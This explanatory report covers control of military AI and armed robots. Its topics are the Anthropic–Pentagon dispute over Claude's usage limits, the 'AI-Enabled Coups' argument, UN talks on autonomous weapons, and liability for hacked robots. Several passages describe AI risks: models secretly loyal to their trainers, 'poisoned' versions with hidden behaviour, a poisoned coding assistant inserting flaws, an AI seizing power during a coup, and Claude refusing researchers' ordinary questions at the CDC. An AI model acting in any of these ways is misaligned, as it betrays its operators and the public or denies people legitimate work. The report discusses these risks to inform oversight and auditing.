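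Musk may have had good reasons to fear escalation, but he didn't answer to Ukrainian voters, and Ukraine had no quick way to appeal his decision. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, and the contract gave an elected government some influence. Governments can misuse that influence too. In February 2025 Reuters reported that US negotiators, during talks about a minerals deal, had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink. Musk denied the report.

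In February 2026, SpaceX gave Ukraine more say over which Starlink terminals work in the country. To stop Russian forces from using smuggled terminals, the company first prevented terminals from working above a certain travel speed, which made them less useful on drones. It then blocked all terminals in Ukraine that weren't on a list approved by the Ukrainian government. Some Ukrainian units that hadn't registered their terminals reportedly lost service too. SpaceX can still switch off any approved terminal, so a robot that relies on Starlink alone can operate only as long as the company allows it.

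### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had much less control over the Pentagon's use of its product. The two disputed the terms of a contract, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude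 without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

In California, the judge suspended the measures in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue there covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The judge found that Anthropic didn't fit this description and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

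The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The law in that case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

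The D.C. Circuit ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. Two weeks before the ruling, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move to other suppliers was well under way. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive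 in three major cases since 2018.

Courts can also act slowly. The two judgments in this case came about six months after the designations. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the measures in the meantime, partly because it didn't want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a military conflict.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how to fight, within the law. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Skydio's chief executive made a similar argument about armed drones.

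The Pentagon also feared that people would die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court found this fear reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Those refusals are fairly weak evidence about military use. According to the California court, they happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

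Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its usage limits. A commander shouldn't have to do that in the middle of a battle. The California judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond those limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

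Anthropic's main argument is that it knows where its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials, from both Republican and Democratic administrations, supported the rehearing request. They warned that companies can't keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

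A company can prohibit the use of its technology in autonomous weapons and still make a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's contracts prohibit using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI says its role is to help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

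The government's argument is weaker where the law is silent, because "all lawful uses" then means whatever the executive chooses. But voters didn't elect Amodei, and another company might set limits that most voters would reject. Much depends on whether the government can buy elsewhere and whether the supplier can interfere after delivery. A Pentagon memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the California judge found that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed copy. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, though testing can miss hidden behaviour.

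An army can plan around refusals it knows about before signing a contract, but it is much harder to plan around a supplier that can cut off service during an attack or a model that unexpectedly refuses an order. Contracts for armed robots should therefore list the prohibited uses and forbid the supplier from stopping the robots remotely without the owner's agreement. The model should also be tested in conditions like those in which soldiers will use it, to find out when it refuses orders.

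### The argument that obedient machines make coups easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators currently need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and that a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems and robots that obey one leader replace them, the leader no longer needs the consent of soldiers and civil servants. The paper names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to attempt such a coup, and warns that it could happen even in an established democracy.

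An army's robots could be dangerous even if no intruder takes them over. They could have perfect encryption and follow every order correctly, and still help a president who refuses to leave office. They could also be secretly loyal to whoever trained them.

On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not carried out the order. Lawmakers voted 190 to 0 that night to end martial law. If Yoon had directly controlled a force of robots, he would not have needed the commander to carry out the order.

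Robots also make it easier to replace people who refuse orders. Suppose clearing a city square takes 3,000 police officers and 10% refuse. The leader has to find 300 replacements, and other officers may notice the gaps and refuse too. If 30 people controlling robots from consoles can do the same work, the same refusal rate leaves the leader only three people to replace. The leader could also choose 30 loyal people in advance.

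The argument depends on machines doing most of the work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar focus on future AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Today's armed robots still need people to operate, maintain and load them, and any of those people can refuse.

### Replies to the argument

Robots would remove the check that soldiers provide when they refuse unlawful orders. That check is unreliable, because soldiers often obey. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and soldiers went on to kill hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Refusal by a few people isn't enough, but it can still help, because a leader who expects some soldiers to refuse has to find others and may decide not to give the order.

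Coups may also need fewer willing participants than the argument suggests. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers tend to side with whoever they expect to win, because they want to avoid fighting each other. Plotters can therefore succeed with a small force if they convince everyone else that they have already won. Robots would help them do this, since a few hundred machines around parliament and the television stations might persuade other soldiers that the coup had succeeded. But the rest of the army could still fight back, which makes total control by one person less likely while armies remain mostly human.

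Another reply is that logs and divided command can restrain leaders. Robots can keep more complete records than soldiers do, and a court can use those records to establish who gave an order. But a leader who expects to control the courts after a coup has little reason to fear a log. Dividing command is more useful because it can stop an attack before it succeeds. As in the quorum calculation, it works only if the key holders are independent, since three generals who owe their jobs to the same president may all approve the same unlawful order.

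Machines that refuse orders could also be dangerous. A guard robot that wrongly classifies an order as unlawful might let saboteurs reach a transformer. An intruder could also try to trigger a refusal, for example with a sign that identifies the saboteurs as a repair crew. Whoever writes the rules for refusing also gains some power over the elected government, which is close to the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic.

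Using AI for a coup could also put the AI in a position to take power for itself. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant pointed out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. This risk gives a careful leader a reason not to try, but it also makes a reckless leader's attempt more dangerous for everyone.

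### What could stop a leader from misusing robots

One remedy is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train their models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and they want government contracts to require this. This is the only main remedy that could still work if everyone with a key supports the coup.

A rule that machines must refuse unlawful orders is also the hardest to rely on. The narrow software in many armed machines can't judge whether an order is lawful. More capable models may not refuse reliably either, judging by Alt's tests with a simulated robot arm. A leader who controls the update key could also install a version of the software without the rule.

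A robot's power to refuse orders should therefore be limited. It might refuse an order to attack parliament, but it should always obey a genuine order to stop shooting. Otherwise, it could keep shooting based on its own interpretation of the law. Even a limited power to refuse will sometimes block a lawful order, so commanders need another way to defend a site, such as human guards.

Splitting authority over the robots doesn't require their software to understand the law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of them to stage a coup. A parliament could have its own guards and a stop key for any robots near its building. The police and army could use separate command servers, and neither should be able to change the other's software. Splitting authority costs more and can slow the response to a real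 attack. It also fails if one leader gradually appoints loyal people to every post, so different institutions should choose the key holders.

AI companies need similar divisions, because they may use their most powerful models internally before anyone outside knows what those models can do. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company could accumulate power this way without outsiders noticing. They propose giving staff different levels of access, having a team and an oversight board supervise internal use, and reporting to selected government agencies. These reports help restrain a company, but the agencies that receive them also need oversight, or the same leader might control both the company and the agencies.

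Independent auditors can check for these protections by testing what a model refuses to do, looking for secret loyalties, and confirming that no one has quietly collected all the override keys. OpenAI has backed a requirement for annual independent audits of AI developers and effective shutdown controls, according to Broadband Breakfast. Audits of armed robots would have to be more frequent, since one update can change what a robot refuses to do.

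Auditors would also have to check the tools programmers use. Banerjee and Aarne imagine spies poisoning an AI coding assistant so that it adds flaws to American software. In their scenario, researchers take nine months to discover the poisoning, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe. An auditor who examined only the robot's final software might miss such a flaw.

Splitting override authority should come first, because it can work even if the AI misjudges an order or the auditors miss something. Audits are needed to check that authority is actually split. Having the AI refuse unlawful orders is worth adding as a last resort, but an army that relied on it alone would be trusting the people who trained the model, and whoever can update it, to decide which orders are lawful.

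## Laws and negotiations on autonomous weapons and police robots

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014 but have not yet agreed on binding rules. Any rules they agree on will apply only to armed conflict, but police and private guards come under human rights law and national law, most of which predates armed robots.

### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

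The GGE adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains non-binding "elements", draft provisions that states could later turn into a treaty or a political declaration.

In its December 2025 draft, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems listed several ways for states to keep autonomous weapons under human judgement and control. One was to operate them under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. A hijacked robot is outside its army's chain of command, so an army that knowingly uses easily hijacked robots would have trouble meeting this standard.

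States were also to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters, such as what it may attack, without human intervention. This would restrain software that keeps learning in the field, but it does little against intruders, because a change made by an intruder, such as adding ambulances to the target list, also counts as human intervention. Requiring the intervention to come from an authorised person would have closed this gap.

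The draft also called for states to be able to deactivate the weapons in a timely manner "and/or" to equip them to destroy or deactivate themselves. The "and/or" would allow a weapon with a timer and no radio receiver.

The final text is weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes. The group removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

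Negotiators probably also dropped or weakened the measure on mission parameters on the evening of the adoption. A United Nations transcript shows that Turkey commented on a paragraph about mission parameters only hours before the adoption. The following week, France told a preparatory meeting that limits on a system's ability to change these parameters were among the elements still missing, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

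The measures on the chain of command and deactivation may have been kept, since neither France nor Human Rights Watch listed them among the losses. Armenia had welcomed the mention of the chain of command in a draft of 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). But after the adoption, Panama complained that the text lacked guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice, which could include guidance on deactivation.

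None of these measures calls for armies to protect their weapons from hackers. Under one of the GGE's 11 guiding principles from 2019, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider safeguards that include "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", as well as the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons. The December draft had no equivalent, and the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, did not mention hacking when he summarised the final elements for the preparatory meeting. India told the same meeting that the elements build on the 2019 principles, so states can still cite the older wording. But that wording is a weak safeguard, because a state can consider the risk of hacking and still field the robot.

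Existing law may offer more protection. International humanitarian law prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. An army arguably can't limit what its robots do if it knows an enemy can redirect them, though no court seems to have considered this argument.

The GGE also left software updates unresolved. The December draft had asked states to review any change that significantly affects a weapon's targeting. France listed reviews of modified weapons among the missing elements, and the US delegation said the group had not had enough time to agree on when and how to carry them out. Without such reviews, an army might check a robot's software when it buys the robot but not after later updates.

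The agreed characterisation of an autonomous weapon may cover more machines than their owners expect. Before its adoption, in den Bosch explained that whether a system qualifies depends on what it can do, not on its purpose or primary function. On that reading, a sentry gun with an automatic mode counts even if its owner always has a person fire it. Including such guns makes sense where hacking is a concern, because an intruder might be able to switch them to automatic.

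### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to letting observers such as the European Union and civil society groups take part in the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The conference ended shortly before five in the morning on Saturday, 21 November.

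The parties gave the GGE two years to develop an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, complained that states had merely agreed to keep talking for a 14th year, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting.

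The mandate is a modest step forward. The GGE previously had to collect elements for a possible instrument, and now it must write one. But any party can still block the result in 2028, and the instrument could be a declaration that states are free to ignore.

Supporters of a treaty have other options. Panama suggested using Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. States could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. A separate treaty could therefore attract many members but would not bind those that stayed out. South Korea and South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned against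 splitting the talks between forums.

### Why states disagree about a treaty

By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 in September. Austria, one of seven states that formally proposed negotiations, argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law differently. It also doubted that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle the questions the GGE had left open.

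Campaigners add that waiting makes agreement harder. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for rules before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. The UN human rights office fears that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, criminals and armed groups will increasingly be able to get them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

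The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those designed or used to target humans directly. The ICRC (2026) would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. It argues that civilians are hard to protect from autonomous weapons because it's difficult to predict and limit what the weapons do. Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that humans can't meaningfully control.

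A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would reduce the harm an intruder could do. If a robot has no software for finding and shooting people, an intruder has to install it or aim each shot over a link that the owner might cut. But the ban wouldn't cover remotely controlled guns, which make up most of the armed robots described so far.

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that IHL fully applies to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and said each state should decide what form human control takes. Under that approach, a requirement for human control would rule out very little.

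The United States also prefers national guidelines to a treaty, and sought flexibility in the September text on human judgement, according to The Straits Times. Its delegation asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It pointed out that the technology and states' use of it are changing quickly. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans had looked for a compromise in November, while Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks.

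Turkey, which exports armed drones, joined the September consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations. It doesn't think control should require a person to direct a weapon constantly, and it opposes using the GGE's work as a step towards a binding instrument. It also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Companies have good reasons to protect both, but an outside inspector who can't see either would have little chance of finding a backdoor.

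International humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, as opponents of a treaty point out, but its general duty to spare civilians doesn't specify whether a robot needs a stop command or who should be able to change its target list. More specific rules would help even if some major armies stayed outside the treaty. Enforcement is the harder problem, because an army could show inspectors a robot that needs human approval for each shot and later remove that requirement with a software update.

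### Military rules in the United States and Britain

The main US policy on these weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each shot.

The directive addresses hacking more directly than the December draft. It defines failures to include enemy cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing and supply-chain tampering, as well as ordinary malfunctions. Designers must include safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. They must also test the weapon against an adaptive enemy and give operators clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The 2012 version barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle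 from choosing new targets after losing its communications link.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, including supervised ones that protect staffed bases from sudden attacks, provided they fire at objects such as incoming missiles and not at people. An autonomous gun that shot intruders at a military power plant would need approval, while one that only shot down drones might not.

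The directive's main weakness is that the Pentagon writes it, applies it and can change it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need. Congress requires the department to report changes within 30 days, but the department doesn't need permission to make them. The GAO also found contracts without cybersecurity requirements years after the directive's first version took effect.

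In Britain, the debate is partly about whether a human must always choose the target or may set limits and let the weapon choose within them. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy opposes weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement appropriate to the context, which leaves room for the second approach. The ministry gave the example of a ship that may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react.

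A House of Lords committee examined Britain's policy on autonomous weapons in *Proceed with Caution*, a December 2023 report. It wanted human control throughout a weapon's life and urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, since regulating these weapons is hard without one. The government declined, partly because it thought a definition could hinder international talks. Britain has also been cautious about a treaty. In September 2025 it did not join France, Germany and 40 other states in declaring that the GGE's draft was ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A year later it asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, without saying whether the result should be binding.

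The ministry's missile example is convincing for ships but much less so for guard robots, because a person climbing a substation fence moves slowly enough for an operator to look at the video and decide. A rule that a human must choose every human target would therefore be a small burden on a guarded site. It would keep a robot from shooting a burglar by mistake only if the operator paid attention, and it would not stop a hijacker who had the operator's password.

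### Why the law of war doesn't cover policing

The CCW originally covered wars between states. An amendment agreed in 2001 extended it to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and isolated acts of violence. The convention would therefore usually not cover the machines in Du Bo's study if a government used them to clear a square. The GGE's final text leaves this gap open. Human Rights Watch reports that the group narrowed its scope from international law in general to IHL alone.

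The law lets soldiers and police shoot people for different reasons. In war, a soldier can generally attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate danger, as long as the fighter hasn't surrendered and isn't too badly wounded to fight. A police officer has to judge what a particular person is doing at that moment. The UN's 1990 principles on the use of force and firearms by law enforcement officials allow officers to shoot people mainly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Officers may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They must normally identify themselves and give a warning, with enough time for the person to respond.

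A robot that chooses its own targets probably could not follow these principles. A profile such as "adult with a rifle" might describe a lawful target on a battlefield, but in a city it could also describe a hunter or a plain-clothes officer. Remote control makes compliance easier but removes the most common justification for police shootings. An operator in another building can't claim he feared for his own life, so he would have to show that somebody else was in danger.

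The UN principles are not binding, but they guide the interpretation of the right to life, which is binding. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, advised states not to develop or use autonomous weapons, in war or peace, unless they have established that such use respects the right to life. China, whose police reportedly use a robot dog that can fire a net without a human decision, signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it, so it is not fully bound by it.

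In the United States, the same constitutional limits apply whether police use force through a robot or in person. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 ruling in *Tennessee v. Garner*, police may not use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. Courts usually apply such limits after somebody is hurt, and only a few places have rules that restrict the robots in advance.

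| Place | Restriction | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Police may not use robots to kill | Less harmful weapons |
| California | Elected officials must approve police use of military equipment, including remotely piloted ground vehicles, at a public meeting | Officials can approve armed robots |
| North Dakota | Police drones may not carry lethal weapons | Tasers, tear gas and ground robots |
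| United States | Drones may not carry dangerous weapons without federal authorisation | Ground robots |

California's law brought San Francisco's original proposal before the city's board, where the public could object to it, but the law does not ban anything. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by banning the sale and use of most armed robots, with exceptions for the military and bomb squads. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems. It requires AI that it classes as high-risk, including some police tools, to resist tampering by outsiders, but this requirement does not ban arming a police robot.

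### Private guards

Private guards usually have fewer powers than police, and in many places they can use force only where any other citizen could. In Britain they can't carry guns at work, while an armed police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, protects civil nuclear sites. A British data centre that wanted a robot with a rifle would therefore need an exemption from the laws that bar its human guards from carrying guns.

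Many US states license private guards to carry guns. Federal regulators can also allow guards at nuclear plants to use weapons that state law would forbid, including machine guns. But neither permission settles whether a machine may fire those weapons.

The closest precedents involve spring guns, firearms rigged to shoot whoever opens a door or trips a wire. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple had set up a shotgun in an unoccupied farmhouse after repeated break-ins. It badly injured the leg of a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld his $30,000 award because an owner may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone merely to protect property. English law has restricted spring guns since the 1820s.

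A robot that shoots trespassers automatically would probably face the same objection, even if its recognition software worked perfectly. Its owner could argue that a robot, unlike a shotgun tied to a door, can tell a burglar from a firefighter and give a warning. That might help if the robot fired only at people threatening somebody's life. But copper thieves at an empty substation usually threaten only property, and neither a human guard nor a robot may kill them for that. Attackers at a nuclear plant may endanger many lives, so the case for lethal force there is much stronger.

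### Who is liable when a hacked robot injures someone?

No court seems to have ruled on an injury caused by a hacked armed robot, so such a case would have to be decided under more general law. Suppose an intruder takes over a patrol robot at a data centre and drives it into a cleaner, breaking her leg. The robot's command link had no authentication, a public advisory had described the flaw two months earlier, and the owner had kept using the robot without extra protection.

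The intruder is guilty of crimes including unauthorised access and assault, and owes the cleaner compensation. But he may be in another country, and nobody may ever identify him, so the cleaner will look for someone with money who could have prevented the attack.

The owner is an obvious defendant. Courts often hold that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the link between an earlier mistake and an injury, but they are less likely to do so if the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. Leaving a robot open to hijacking is careless because somebody might hijack it. The advisory also makes it hard for this owner to claim that the attack was unforeseeable. An owner who had isolated the robot and installed every update would have a much better defence. If the cleaner worked directly for the owner, however, workers' compensation might replace her right to sue him.

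The maker may be liable as well. In the United States, the cleaner could argue that the robot's lack of authentication was a design defect, because a safer design was available at reasonable cost. A new European Union product liability directive makes such claims easier for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider cybersecurity when deciding whether a product is defective. Under the directive, a maker can also be liable for failing to provide a necessary security update, and a hacker's part in the injury doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim.

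If police owned the robot, the cleaner's claim would be harder to win in the United States. Federal civil rights law makes a city pay only if its own policy or practice caused the violation, and a hijacked robot would not be carrying out city policy. She would probably have to show that officials knew about the danger and deliberately ignored it. She might also sue for ordinary negligence under state law, though many states limit claims against cities.

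Service members and bystanders harmed by military robots have even fewer legal options. Under a 1988 US Supreme Court ruling, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a company can avoid liability for a defective military design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The ruling gives manufacturers a reason to tell the Pentagon about flaws, but not necessarily to fix them.

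If an enemy takes over a commander's robot and shoots civilians with it, the enemy is guilty of the war crime, and the takeover alone does not make the commander guilty. Under the December draft, however, people remain responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS". Those decisions include sending out a robot with a known flaw near a crowded market, which could breach the duty to take precautions even if nobody on the commander's side intended any harm.

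The cleaner also has to prove what happened. An intruder may have deleted the robot's log, in which case the owner might blame the maker and the maker might blame the owner's network. Under the EU directive, a court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence and presume that the robot was defective if the maker refuses. But the maker can't produce a log that no longer exists, so the owner should keep a copy on a computer that neither the robot nor its server can alter.
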